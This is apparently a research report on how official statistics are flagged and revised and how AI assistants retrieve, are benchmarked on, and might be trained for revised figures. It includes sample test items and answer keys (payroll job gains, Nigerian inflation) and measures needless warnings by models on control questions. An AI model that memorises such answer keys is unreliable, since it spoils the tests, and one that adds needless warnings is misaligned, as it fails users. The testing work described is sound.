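Eurostat, the World Bank and many other bodies exchange data using a standard called SDMX (Statistical Data and Metadata eXchange). SDMX's *Code list for Observation Status* (2025) has 23 codes for the status of a value. The flags that Eurostat attaches to its data follow the same scheme in lower case. These matter most for revisions and breaks:

| SDMX | Eurostat | Meaning |
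|---|---|---|
| B | b | First value after a break |
| D | d | Definition differs |
| E | e | Estimated |
| F | f | Forecast |
| P | p | Provisional |
| U | u | Low reliability |

Neither list has a code for a value that the agency has already revised. P means that a revision is almost certainly coming. If the Bureau of Labor Statistics used these codes for its September 2026 job gain, it could attach P to all three values (29,000, 60,000 and 3,000), so a program that read only the latest one could not detect that the figure had changed twice. Portugal's statistical office, INE, has a sign for "rectified" values, separate from its signs for preliminary and provisional ones, but it doesn't supply the old number.

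SDMX lets a program treat a value without a status code as A (normal), so a missing code can mean either that the value has no known problem or that nobody filled in the field. In November 2025 SDMX added a code for unknown status, which removes the ambiguity if agencies use it.

Some values need two codes. For example, SDMX notes that the first value after a change of method may also be an estimate. Eurostat's former web service left out such combinations, according to a migration guide in its *API* documentation, but the current one includes them.

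Since January 2025, Eurostat has kept its confidentiality codes in a second list, where a capital P refers to a type of confidentiality agreement. A program that merges the two lists and ignores capitalization could mistake that P for the lowercase p that means "provisional".

### One row, annotated

The row below uses a format and a series code from Eurostat's *API* guide. The values and flags are invented.

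| Series | 2025-11 | 2025-12 | 2026-01 | 2026-02 | 2026-03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M,I2015,CA,B,IS-IP,AT | 97.2 | 98.1 | 104.6 b | 103.9 p | : |

The series code has six parts:

- M: monthly
- I2015: an index that equals 100 in 2015
- CA: adjusted for the calendar but not for the season
- B: mining and quarrying
- IS-IP: production index
- AT: Austria

The *b* after January's value marks a break, and the *p* after February's marks a provisional value. The colon means March's value is not available.

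Suppose a user asks how much Austrian mining output grew between December and February. An assistant that requests only those two months receives 98.1 and 103.9 p and calculates growth of 5.9%. It gets no warning of the break, because the flag is attached to January. To find a break between two dates, a program has to request every value between them and check all the flags.

The European Central Bank's database can store information that would help with the next step. Along with the status code, the ECB can attach a comment and a *pre-break value*, which is the figure for the break period under the old method. If January's pre-break value were 98.6, the link factor would be 104.6 / 98.6, or 1.061. Multiplying December's 98.1 by this factor gives 104.1, so output fell by about 0.2% on a comparable basis. This only works if the agency calculated January's figure under both methods and entered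 the old-method result.

### What copies leave out

A value such as "103.9 p" combines a number and a letter, so a program that loads the data into a spreadsheet has to separate them. If the program keeps only the numbers, it loses the flags that mark breaks and provisional values. Anyone who later uses that copy has to go back to the agency to recover them.

An older Eurostat guide allows writers to mark estimated and provisional values with italics. Software that extracts plain text from a web page usually discards italics, so an assistant that reads the result can't tell these values from the others.

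Copies can also make it harder to tell forecasts from measurements. The *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF's main set of economic forecasts, contains past and future years in the same series, and separate metadata gives the last year with actual data. ONE's *WEO coverage and known issues* describes software that reads this dataset. For about 10.7% of the series that have data, the IMF gives that year as a fiscal year, such as FY2023/24. The software shortens this to 2023, so its users can't tell that the year was fiscal.

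Some copies do keep the codes. DBnomics, a free site that gathers data from many agencies, has separate columns for quality, revision and status in its copy of a French series, *Gross operating surplus*. The series ends in 2023, and the warning that the French agency has stopped it is in the title, so a program should read more than the codes.

### Asking a database for an old figure

Status codes describe the current value. To answer a question about a past decision, an assistant also needs the value available at the time, which many databases overwrite. When Eurostat revises data, the old values are "permanently lost" unless somebody has stored a copy, known as a vintage. Eurostat publishes vintages only for unemployment, industrial production and GDP, about two months after the original release.

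Because of that delay, an assistant may be unable to find the original value of a recently revised figure. Eurostat published its figure for euro area growth in the third quarter of 2026 on 30 October, so the vintage tables should include it from around the end of December. If Eurostat revised the figure in early December, an assistant asked a week later for the October value would find it in neither the main database nor the vintage tables.

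The request options in Eurostat's *API Statistics* guide let a program choose countries, years and other categories, but they don't let it request the data as they stood on an earlier date. Eurostat lists the date of the last data update for each table. An assistant that has saved a figure can use this date to decide whether to check it again, though the date doesn't show which values changed.

A program can request previous versions of ECB data by adding the includeHistory parameter to its request. Italy's statistical office, Istat, lists the same parameter in its API specification. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, lets a program request the first or last few vintages, or those from a chosen period, but only for its real-time data. An option in a specification doesn't guarantee that the agency kept the old values, so a developer should test it on a series with a known revision. For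 US series, ALFRED is the obvious choice.

### Letting the model write the query

The IMF has built an assistant, StatGPT, that retrieves figures from official databases instead of generating them. A language model turns the user's question into a query, an official agency's API runs it, and the user receives the published figure. In *StatGPT*, Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary chatbots often produce "reasonable" but incorrect figures. In earlier slides, Tebrake described the concern behind the project, which is that users will ignore the usual disclaimer because the results look plausible.

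The IMF team tested ChatGPT by asking for a table of growth rates for the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest World Economic Outlook. Conversable Economist quotes the prompt and the results:

| How the team asked | Times asked | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | 10 | 34% |
| A new conversation each time | 10 | 17% |
| Same conversation, with the report loaded | 5 | 14% |

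Each table should hold 56 growth rates, for seven countries and eight years. The percentages presumably count individual rates, because 34% of ten tables is not a whole number. A rate copied from an older issue of the report would also count as an error, so some of the errors may have been outdated official figures rather than invented ones.

Surprisingly, loading the report didn't help. There were only five attempts, all in one conversation, so the model may have misread a table once and then repeated the mistake. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model will quote a document correctly just because it has it.

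StatGPT's design removes copying errors. Tebrake and colleagues write that it retrieves the exact published figures "every time". But the model still selects which figure to request, and it can send a valid query for net debt when the user meant gross debt.

An exact figure can mislead an assistant if it comes without information about breaks and vintages. Queries for Nigerian inflation just before and just after the 2025 rebasing could have returned two exact figures that an assistant should not compare. A query for the latest data gives the wrong answer to a question about what officials knew last year. A query to the World Economic Outlook for a recent year may return a forecast. To handle these cases, StatGPT or any similar tool must request the status codes, notes and release dates along with the value, and the database must contain them.

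### How often a model writes the right query

*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) measured this with Eurostat data. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs for 30 tasks, such as calculating the gap between women's and men's unemployment or ranking countries. Each task named the dataset, so the model didn't have to find it. Necula ran every task three times under each of four conditions, for 360 runs in total.

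In the first condition, the model received only the task and the required output format. In the second, it also received a card listing the dataset's categories, codes and units. The other two conditions included the card and gave the model up to three attempts in total if a program failed to run or produced output in an invalid format. In one of these, the model received an error message before trying again, while in the other it received only the original request again.

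An answer was exact only if the program ran and had the right dataset, filters, layout, values and unit:

| Condition | Exact answers | Programs that ran | Wrong answers among those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 27.8% | 78.9% | 64.8% |
| With metadata | 51.1% | 76.7% | 33.3% |
| Metadata, retries and error messages | 76.7% | 100% | 23.3% |
| Metadata and retries | 76.7% | 96.7% | 20.7% |

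Metadata mostly helped the model choose the right categories. With the metadata card, the number of cases with wrong filters fell from 39 to four out of 90. Eurostat's codes are short and cryptic, and the model often had to guess them without the card.

The error messages had no measurable benefit beyond that of the extra attempts, but that estimate is uncertain by roughly 12 points in either direction. The messages also covered only technical failures. A message that pointed out a wrong unit might have helped more.

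The retries probably helped less than the table suggests. They added 14 exact answers (16 percentage points) in the group with error messages and 10 (11 points) in the group without. The rest of the 25.6-point rise came from better first attempts. All three groups with metadata began with the same prompt, but their first attempts gave 46, 55 and 59 exact answers out of 90, presumably by chance. A safety rule also caused 15 of the failures in the single-attempt group by rejecting programs that imported a common Python module.

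A retry also can't fix an error that nobody notices. Even with metadata and three attempts, more than one in five of the programs that ran gave a wrong answer, most often because the layout or unit was wrong. Necula recommends separately checking the dataset, codes, unit and calculation before the user sees the result. This check would be cheap, since a run costs about two US cents.

The scoring did not cover flags or vintages. A program could get full marks for a provisional value without marking it as provisional, or for a change calculated across a break. Listing known breaks alongside the codes on the cards seems worth trying, since the model made good use of the codes.

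### Dutch tables and strict scoring

Incomplete instructions about the output format can distort such results. In Necula's first version, the instructions did not specify how to label the entries in a ranking or whether to give units as codes or words. The third condition scored 53.3% under those instructions and 76.7% once they were complete.

*A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (Lageweg, Goes and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 607 questions about data from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics agency. The models had to write queries in SQL, the standard database language, using a catalogue of more than 1,000 tables in English and more than 1,000 in Dutch. GPT 6 matched the expected output on only 10% of the English questions and 3% of the Dutch ones.

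However, many of the other answers were right. One question asked how much electricity the culture and sports sector in Amstelveen used in 2010. GPT 6 returned the correct amount, but the expected answer also had columns for the region, year and sector. When the researchers supplied the correct tables, 17% to 53% of the answers, depending on the run, had the right data and values but failed even a lenient version of the match.

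Lageweg and colleagues also gave partial credit by scoring how well the measures and categories in each query overlapped with the expected ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT 6 scored 0.87 in English when it had the correct tables and 0.62 when software had to find them first. The software put all the necessary tables among its top five results for 65% of English questions and 56% of Dutch ones. Given the correct tables, the models' most common mistake was choosing the wrong category, and all four often made it on the same questions.

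The Dutch data contain several relevant kinds of break. Statistics Netherlands changed how it calculates electricity prices in the consumer price index in 2023, municipalities merge, and "green energy" includes biomass in one table but not in another. The benchmark's extensive metadata can include definitions and calculation methods, but the test has no questions about figures whose method changed, which Lageweg and colleagues leave for future work. Their software already rejects queries that add up incompatible units, such as a weight and an amount of money. If the metadata marked breaks in machine-readable form, the software could also reject growth rates calculated across a break.

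### Connectors for assistants

Several companies sell or give away *connectors*, which let an assistant query a statistical database directly. Connectors differ in how much of the statistical agency's information they pass on. Anysite's connector for Eurostat returns a status field with each value, and that field can carry a break flag. Its sample request can select countries and years but has no field for requesting the data as it stood on a given date.

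API3 offers another Eurostat connector. According to its description, figures can carry flags for provisional and estimated values, and the connector signs each answer to confirm what Eurostat had published when it read the data. An assistant that saved these signed answers would gradually build its own revision archive, though signing can't recover older vintages.

Macrobond (2026), a commercial data provider, launched a connector for banks and investors in June. Its customers need an additional licence for vintages, and Macrobond warns that some series have none. DBnomics stores every vintage, but according to an old reply in its *Data Vintages* forum thread, users could not request an individual series from a stored vintage through the API.

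Ukraine's official statistics platform, like the IMF, has an assistant called StatGPT that answers questions in ordinary language (Lviv IT Cluster, 2025). The platform follows the SDMX standard, so it can store codes that mark breaks and provisional values. Users will see these codes only if statisticians enter them and the assistant displays them.

### What "AI-ready" should include

The UN Statistical Commission held a seminar in February 2026 on making official data "AI-ready", according to UN DESA, the UN's economic and social department. Tebrake and colleagues call for open APIs, richer metadata and stronger data governance, and propose a shared index of official statistics that AI tools could search.

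Richer metadata could mean only better titles and definitions, which would help a model find the right series but not the right vintage. For a US federal statistic such as the September 2026 job gain, a more useful record would look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Value | +3,000 |
| Status | Provisional |
| Published | 4 December 2026 |
| Previous value | +60,000, published 6 November 2026 |
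| First value | +29,000, published 2 October 2026 |
| Reasons for revision | Late or corrected replies, new seasonal adjustment |
| Next scheduled revision | February 2027 |

An assistant with this record would not need a second search to answer a question about the latest estimate, the first announcement or what was known in mid-November. A series with a break would need two more fields, one for the date of the break and one for the value under the old method.

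The Bureau of Labor Statistics already publishes nearly all of this information, but spreads it across news releases, vintage tables, technical notes and a release calendar. Combining it for every series would be a lot of work. Payrolls would be a sensible place to start, because they are revised often and many people ask about them.

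## How can the behaviour be tested against real revision histories?

A complete list of a figure's published values, with their dates, can also serve as an answer key. For the September 2026 job gain, the list is 29,000, 60,000 and 3,000. A tester can ask a model for the figure as of any date and check the answer with software. Revision archives hold such lists for a huge number of series.

### Where to find past vintages

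ALFRED, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis launched in 2006, had vintages for more than 730,000 series in May 2024, according to the bank's *Archival FRED*. Most of these histories are short. The FRED Blog's *ALFRED at 15* (2021) explains that ALFRED generally starts saving vintages only when a series joins FRED, the bank's database of current figures. In the bank's *Releases*, vintages of retail sales go back to 1966, but those of average price data go back only to 2019.

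The Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* has far fewer series but goes back further for many of them. The bank's *Changes to the Real-Time Data Set* mentions vintages from November 1965 onwards. The data set now also includes 24 series on gross domestic income.

For other countries, the OECD's *Short-term Economic Statistics Revisions* has monthly snapshots of published figures. The Dallas Fed's *About the real-time historical dataset for the OECD* describes an extension that researchers compiled from printed volumes. The UK's Office for National Statistics publishes revision tables for individual series such as GDP, so a tester has to check each table's start date and notes.

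| Archive | Coverage | Earliest vintages | Method notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFRED | Over 730,000 series | 1927 for industrial production, much later for most series | Title and units of each vintage |
| Philadelphia Fed | Major US economic series | November 1965 | General notes on the variables |
| OECD | Key short-term indicators, mainly for member countries | January 1999, or 1962 for 26 countries with the Dallas Fed's extension | Notes on each country's methods |
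| UK revision tables | Individual series such as GDP | Depends on the table | Depends on the table |

ALFRED's record of titles and units can help a tester find breaks. The FRED Blog's *What can ALFRED do for you?* counts eight comprehensive updates of US GDP between 1991 and 2023, each with a new reference year. A tester could search for changes in units and then read the agency's release to learn what else changed. This search would miss a new method that did not change the title or units.

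Monthly snapshots can also miss short-lived errors. In January 2021, for example, an index of economic policy uncertainty showed a false 300% spike, which its publisher corrected the next day. The archives contain mistakes too. In September 2000 the Philadelphia Fed filled gaps in its money-supply data and deleted three wrong values for corporate profits. A tester should save a copy of the data, because the archive may later return different values for the same vintage.

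### Building one test item

The October 2026 job gain shows the steps:

1. Choose the series, reference period and as-of date. Here they are seasonally adjusted US payrolls, October 2026 and 5 December 2026.
2. Save every value published by the as-of date. There are two, 165,000 from 6 November and 144,000 from 4 December.
3. Write the question as a user might ask it: "How many jobs did the US add in October?"
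4. Fix the accepted answer, 144,000, and decide how much rounding to allow before running any model.

In a request to ALFRED, the parameters realtime_start and realtime_end specify which dates' published data to return. Both default to today's date, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Real-Time Periods*, so a script that omits them may produce a different answer key after the next release.

ALFRED stores the level of payroll employment, so the tester has to calculate October's gain by subtracting September's level from October's within the same vintage. Taking October's level from the November release and September's from the December release gives a gain of 222,000. Swapping the releases gives 87,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published neither number, but a script that mixes vintages could record either one as the correct answer.

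As-of dates should avoid release days, because the official figure can change during the day. On 4 December, the official October figure was 165,000 until the new release came out at 8:30 a.m. in Washington.

The question also needs a year unless the conversation makes it obvious. For October 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics first published a loss of 105,000 jobs, then revised it to 173,000. Its November 2026 release put the loss at 140,000. The same release has no unemployment rate for October 2025 because the government shutdown prevented the household survey. The missing rate is a useful test item because any rate the model gives as official must be wrong.

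### Six types of question

A test needs several types of question, because a model that always gives the newest number would do well on some and badly on others. These examples assume that the user asks on 5 December 2026:

| Type | Example | Accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Latest value | How many jobs did the US add in October? | 144,000 |
| Value as of a date | What was the official September job gain on 15 November? | 60,000 |
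| First print | What September job gain did the Bureau first announce? | 29,000 |
| Comparison across a break | How far did Nigerian inflation fall between December 2024 and January 2025? | The published rates, 34.80% and 24.48%, are not comparable |
| Superseded figure | Write a paragraph about the 165,000 jobs the US added in October. | Uses 144,000, or says that the Bureau has revised the 165,000 |
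| Control | Did US employers add jobs in October? | Yes, with no warning |

September works better than October for the second and third types of question. October's first published figure, 165,000, was still current in mid-November, so an answer of 165,000 wouldn't show whether the model had understood "first announced" or "on 15 November".

Some first-print questions, such as whether November's jobs report beat expectations, don't mention the first print. Economists had expected 90,000 new jobs, according to PBS News, so the accepted answer should compare that forecast with the initially reported loss of 6,000.

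Controls should resemble the questions that need a warning but not need one themselves. For example, a user might write, "On 6 November the Bureau reported 165,000 new jobs for October." That remains correct after the figure is revised, so the model shouldn't object. Pairing this with the question that uses the superseded figure shows whether a model takes the date into account or objects to any old number.

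A single month can provide both a question that needs a warning about revisions and a control question that doesn't. The Bureau first estimated that the US lost 17,000 jobs in January 2008, then raised the loss to 22,000 that March. By March 2021 the estimate was a gain of 11,000. The answer to "Did the US lose jobs in January 2008?" is therefore a plain yes as of mid-March 2008, but no as of March 2021, with a mention of the earlier figures.

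### What to measure

Five measures cover most of the behaviour:

- Correct value: the share of answers that match the vintage the question calls for.
- Vintage stated: the share of answers that say when the agency published the figure.
- Breaks flagged: the share of comparisons across a break where the model says what changed.
- Needless flags: the share of controls where the model adds a warning.
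- Unpublished values: the share of answers that match no vintage at all.

The last measure separates two kinds of error. If a model gives 60,000 for September as of 5 December, it has found a real figure but missed a revision. If it gives 45,000, it may have invented the number, mixed two vintages or misread a table. Checking for later releases would help with the first error but probably not the second.

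A test also has to count warnings that users don't need. *Recall* is the share of items needing a warning that get one, and *precision* is the share of all warnings that are needed. Suppose 100 items need a warning and 100 don't:

| | Warnings where needed | Needless warnings | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 90 / 100 = 90% | 90 / 150 = 60% |
| Always warns | 100 | 100 | 100 / 100 = 100% | 100 / 200 = 50% |

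Recall alone would put the model that always warns first, although it makes no judgement at all.

Precision also depends on the mix of questions. In ordinary use, perhaps only one question in ten needs a warning. Out of 1,000 questions, Model A would then give 90 needed warnings and 540 needless ones, so its precision would fall to 14%. The share of controls with a needless warning stays at 60% whatever the mix, so it is easier to compare between tests.

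With 100 independent items, a recall of 90% has a margin of error of about six points. Real items are rarely independent, because one benchmark revision changes 21 months of unadjusted payroll figures at once. A tester should therefore draw items from many releases and several series.

### A test built from Norwegian law

Nicolaysen (2026), in *norregel*, used a similar design for numbers in Norwegian law, such as tax rates, benefit amounts and age limits. Software extracted the values and their dates from official texts and produced 916 questions, each asking for a value on a stated date. Because the benchmark includes each rule's history, the scorer can tell an outdated answer from one that is simply wrong. These are the results for three models on the 880 questions in the main analysis:

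| Model | Correct | Outdated | Wrong | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.7% | 6.5% | 46.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.2% | 6.5% | 40.9% | 12.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 5.5% | 94.0% |

Only a small share of the wrong answers were outdated values. Of the 408 wrong answers from Opus 5.5, 359 matched no value in the rule's history, though some may have been values from before that history starts. The models had no documents, so the results reflect only recall from training. An assistant with search would probably give fewer made-up numbers and might repeat more outdated ones.

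Lucky guesses can distort the count of outdated answers. In a second run, Nicolaysen expected models to give more outdated answers about values that took effect after their knowledge cutoff. Across five models, the outdated share was 17.8 percentage points higher for those values. But the newer items also had more past values, about eight to ten on average versus six for the older ones, so a random guess was more likely to match one.

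Nicolaysen therefore repeated the analysis and counted an answer as outdated only if it matched the most recent value that differed from the correct one. The difference fell to 3.9 points, with a 95% interval from −3.6 to 12.7. Nicolaysen concludes that the evidence for the effect is not robust. The stricter count may be too low, because only 56% of outdated answers across all models matched the most recent differing value, and the rest may include older values that the models had memorised.

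The problem could be worse for payrolls, since a typical figure changes about 12 times. Suppose a month has 13 published values spread across a range of 300,000 jobs, and the scorer accepts any answer within 5,000 of one of them. If the accepted ranges don't overlap, they cover 130,000 jobs, so a random guess within the 300,000 range would match some vintage about 43% of the time. A tester should keep the tolerance small and report how often random guesses would match.

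A question can't be used to tell an outdated answer from a correct one if the previous value is the same as the correct value, as it was in 219 of the 880 Norwegian questions. Nicolaysen also reopened the question set three times before running any model, the first time because 24 questions asked about a date before the value applied.

### Where the question puts the date

In July 2025 Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 and abolished its districts. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) contains 7,995 questions about the change. Where the reform changed an answer, the benchmark usually stores the old one too. It also includes places that the reform didn't change, so testers can tell whether a model is out of date or knows little about Vietnamese geography in general. A test on revised statistics could similarly include months whose figures the agency didn't revise.

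At least 20 of the 67 models Phan and Nguyen tested had information about the reform but didn't always use it. When asked plain questions about old addresses, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. Adding a post-reform date to the question raised this to as much as 100%.

For most models, putting the date in the question prevented more outdated answers than putting it in the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives before the conversation. Phan and Nguyen ran this comparison once, on 80 addresses, after seeing their main results, so the exact percentages could change in a repeat.

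Few users write "as of 5 December 2026" in their questions, so a test that always includes the date could overstate how well an assistant performs in ordinary use. Each item should therefore have three versions: one without a date, one with the date in the system prompt, and one with the date in the question.

### When an old version is the right answer

Office records pose the same problem as official figures when somebody corrects a number in an email and the original stays in a report. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulates 30 workplace projects with 7,140 messages, documents, charts and other records. It keeps the old versions and includes 1,613 questions, of which 212 are about a value at a particular time or its history, such as "What was the deadline at 14:00?" Another 212 are about records that contradict each other.

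The table gives the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model overall, when it received 10 or 50 records from a search:

| Questions | 10 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|
| All | 52.6% | 68.0% |
| Values at a past time and revision histories | 32.5% | 56.1% |
| Conflicting records | 36.3% | 55.2% |

Accuracy on revision histories rose by nearly 24 points when the model had more records, so the search probably caused many of the errors by missing a necessary record. But even with 50 records, the model got 44% of these questions wrong. A test with official figures could separate search failures from other errors by giving the model the full list of vintages in one version and making it search in another.

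Lee and colleagues used language models to write much of the material, and simulated corrections may be easier or harder to follow than real ones. But simulation has the advantage that a model can't have memorised the answers.

### Memorised and expired answers

A model might answer a question about January 2008 correctly because its training data included an article about that revision. Such a question can test memory, but a correct answer is weak evidence that the model checks for new figures. A test of checking should use revisions published after the model's knowledge cutoff.

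Laws change too slowly to supply many recent items. Opus 5.5's stated cutoff is June 2026, and of the questions Nicolaysen could use to compare values from before and after the cutoff, only one concerned a later value. Payrolls are much better, because the monthly total alone supplies about 24 new revisions a year, and individual industries supply many more. Developers' stated cutoffs may be wrong, so it is safer to leave a gap of a few months after the stated date.

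A published test can also end up in the training data of later models. A tester can reduce this risk by writing new questions after each release and keeping some private. Developers who use these questions to set rewards in training need a separate set for testing.

Answer keys go out of date as well. The figure of 144,000 for October 2026 will probably change when the Bureau publishes its third estimate in January 2027, so a test that uses live search needs a new key each time somebody runs it. The alternative is to give the question a fixed date and limit the search tool to pages saved by then. This allows fair comparisons of models over several years, but the saved collection has fewer misleading pages than the web.

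### Scoring the answers

Unclear rules about output format can make a good model look bad, as they did in the Eurostat experiment, but clear rules can also penalise useful answers. In the Norwegian test, the last line must contain only the value, and the scorer rejects a line with two numbers. An assistant that wrote "144,000, revised from 165,000" there would get no credit, although this is exactly what many users need. The instructions should specify that the explanation goes above the last line.

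A scorer should also count refusals separately from unreadable answers, because without search, saying "I don't know" is often better than giving an old number. The Norwegian test puts both in the "uninterpretable" class. Claude Opus 4.5 gave uninterpretable answers to 30 of 36 questions about values that took effect after its cutoff, but to only 39 of 531 about earlier values, so it was probably declining to answer when it didn't know. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave a number, and only one of its 36 answers about values after its cutoff was uninterpretable.

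Software can compare numbers, but a person or another model usually has to decide whether an answer contains an adequate warning. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested model judges on the similar task of noticing when an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced.

The study used 48 cases in which a new standard had replaced an old one. For each, the researchers wrote one answer that wrongly cited the old standard and three correct answers. The first correct answer cited the new standard, and the second cited the old standard on a date before its replacement. The third cited an older standard that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

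The judges saw the title, date and abstract of both documents. When they also had a correct record of which standards were still in force, they caught nearly every error, but a simple lookup in the record would do the same. The researchers then removed half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed those old standards as still in force. The table gives the number of errors each judge caught among the 24 affected answers:

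| Judge | Documents only | Documents and faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Every judge did worse with the faulty record than with no record. Telling them that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude, but it also brought back false alarms about documents still in force. All the false alarms about updated standards involved documents with nearly identical titles, so the judges may have been reacting partly to the similar titles.

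A judge with an incomplete list of vintages could make the same mistake. If the list stopped at the November release, the judge might approve 165,000 even when it had also been given a December article. The study used documents rather than statistics, and its table covers only 24 cases, but it is a good reason to have software check the numbers. Rules can work well for short answers. Phan and Nguyen's rule-based scorer agreed closely with both authors' blind labels (Cohen's kappa was 0.91 and 0.89).

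The model judge then only has to decide what a warning is about. Shah and colleagues counted an error as caught only if the judge gave the right reason, and a test of warnings should likewise count a warning only if it identifies the right problem. For the Nigerian comparison, "inflation figures may be revised" shouldn't count, because the problem is the new method. A person should also check a sample of the judge's decisions, including some on controls.

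### Is there already a test of official revisions?

None of these three benchmarks tests revisions to official statistics. The Norwegian and Vietnamese tests cover facts that changed in the world, such as a tax rate that applied until the end of a year. When the Bureau replaced 60,000 with 3,000, only the estimate of September's hiring changed. A question about a revision therefore needs both a reference period and an as-of date, while a question about a tax rate needs only one date. The simulated office records come closer, because colleagues correct earlier numbers, but those numbers aren't official statistics.

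Phan and Nguyen compare their benchmark with ten others, most of which draw on Wikidata or Wikipedia. They describe none of the ten as built from revised statistics.

The closest published work is the Federal Reserve study by Crane and colleagues of first prints and revised GDP figures, but it had no questions about breaks or superseded figures. OfficeQA Pro requires the latest revised value, but its main score counts missed revisions together with misread tables and calculation errors. There doesn't seem to be a public test of all six types of question yet. A first version could be small, with 100 items that need a warning and 100 that don't, drawn from US payrolls, GDP and a few rebased price indices.

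## How can the behaviour be trained?

Nobody seems to have published a study that trains an assistant on revision archives. The closest work is a September 2026 proposal for a forecasting model, which so far has results only on synthetic data. Researchers have tested several methods that a developer could combine, though mostly on other changing facts, such as who holds an office.

### Text that carries its date

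Models mix vintages partly because much of their training text is undated, so one remedy is to add the dates. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) tried this with T5, a Google language model, and news articles from 2010 to 2018. They trained one version on the plain articles, another with a prefix such as "year: 2014" before each text, and nine more models, one for each year.

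The test asked each version to complete statements whose answer changes over time, such as which team a footballer plays for. The scores run from 0 to 100 and give partial credit:

| Training | Questions about 2010–2018 | Questions about 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| No dates | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| One model per year | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| Date prefix | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The gains from adding dates are small, but some of the corrected errors are outdated answers, which matter here. When asked who chaired the Federal Reserve in 2019, the model trained without dates named Janet Yellen, who had left in 2018, while the model trained with dates named Jerome Powell. After further training on 2019 articles, the model without dates also got worse on earlier years, while the one with dates lost little as long as no more than about 60% of the training text was new.

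A prefix that gives only the year is too coarse for official statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published all three values for September 2026 in the same year, so the prefix "year: 2026" would not distinguish them. The prefix would need to include the day of publication, which Dhingra and colleagues did not test.

The order of the training text matters too. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) trained small models on dated records of 25,000 invented people who changed jobs between 2000 and 2024. Models trained on the records in chronological order did well on the latest years but forgot the earlier ones, while models trained on the same records in shuffled order did well on all years.

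The likely reason is that when a person's records are in chronological order, neighbouring ones usually agree, so a model can predict the employer without using the year. In shuffled text, conflicting employers appear close together and only the year distinguishes them. The same should apply to vintages of a statistic. A model that reads articles from October, November and December in mixed order has to use each article's date to predict the figure it gives for September's job gain.

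Models trained on records in chronological order needed 27% to 58% fewer steps to learn a new fact than models trained on shuffled records. Zhao and Zhu got most of the benefits of both methods by shuffling the older records and keeping recent ones in order. That mix looks suitable for statistics, though nobody has tried it on them.

### Models that stop at a date

A stricter method is to train a model only on text from before a fixed date, so that it can't know what happened later. Researchers call such models *chronologically consistent*. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents two series, each with a model for every year from 1999 to 2024. ChronoBERT classifies text, and ChronoGPT writes it. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents twelve models trained with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*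 (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger series, PIT-4B, trained for the same years.

The table compares the 2024 model of each series with ordinary models. The three rows use different sets of tests, so scores can only be compared within a row.

| Model | Parameters | Average score | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoBERT | 149 million | 85.5 | BERT 84.5, Llama 3.1 (8 billion) 86.3 |
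| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | 41.8 | SmolLM (1.7 billion) 41.1 |
| PIT-4B | 4 billion | 58.1 | Gemma 3 (4 billion) 69.2, LLaMA (7 billion) 66.1 |

Kelly and colleagues say that avoiding later knowledge reduces performance "very little". Their table is less encouraging, because PIT-4B's average is about the same as an ordinary Gemma model's at a quarter of the size (58.5). They attribute the gap mainly to scale, but the models also differ in their training data, so the effect of the date limit alone is unclear. DatedGPT, like other small models, scored about 24% on a four-choice test of academic knowledge, which is no better than guessing, and none of these models is close to a current assistant in ability.

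Chronologically consistent models have no later knowledge to ignore. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that telling an ordinary model to disregard what it knows leaves a 52% gap between simulated and true ignorance. A chronologically consistent model could therefore help reconstruct how people might have read a jobs report when it came out.

Limiting training data by date would not separate the vintages, however, because a model whose data stopped at the end of 2026 would still have read all three values for September. Training a separate model for every release date would also take a lot of computing, since each DatedGPT model took about 2,000 hours on a single A100 chip. *TiMoE* (2025) describes a method that needs less computing. Parts of one model learn from different two-year periods, and the system switches off any part whose period is later than the question's date. This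 model did about 3% better than ordinary models of similar size on questions about dated facts, but two-year periods are far too long for monthly figures.

### Example answers from an archive

Developers also train assistants on example questions with good answers, and an archive can supply these in large numbers. Four examples could come from one month's job gain:

| Question | Right answer |
|---|---|
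| What was the official September job gain on 15 October 2026? | 29,000 |
| What was it on 15 November 2026? | 60,000 |
| What was it on 5 December 2026? | 3,000 |
| How many jobs did the US add in September? (asked on 5 December) | About 3,000, according to the 4 December release; the first estimate was 29,000 |

The training questions are almost the same, so a model can get them all right only by working out which date matters in each. The set also needs control questions where the date doesn't matter, or the model may learn to discuss dates unnecessarily.

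Each training example should contain the archive record, or a request to the archive, and the number in the answer should come from there. If an example contains only the question and the number, the model learns to state from memory figures that will go out of date. When the example includes a record, developers can also use invented series, which the model can't have memorised.

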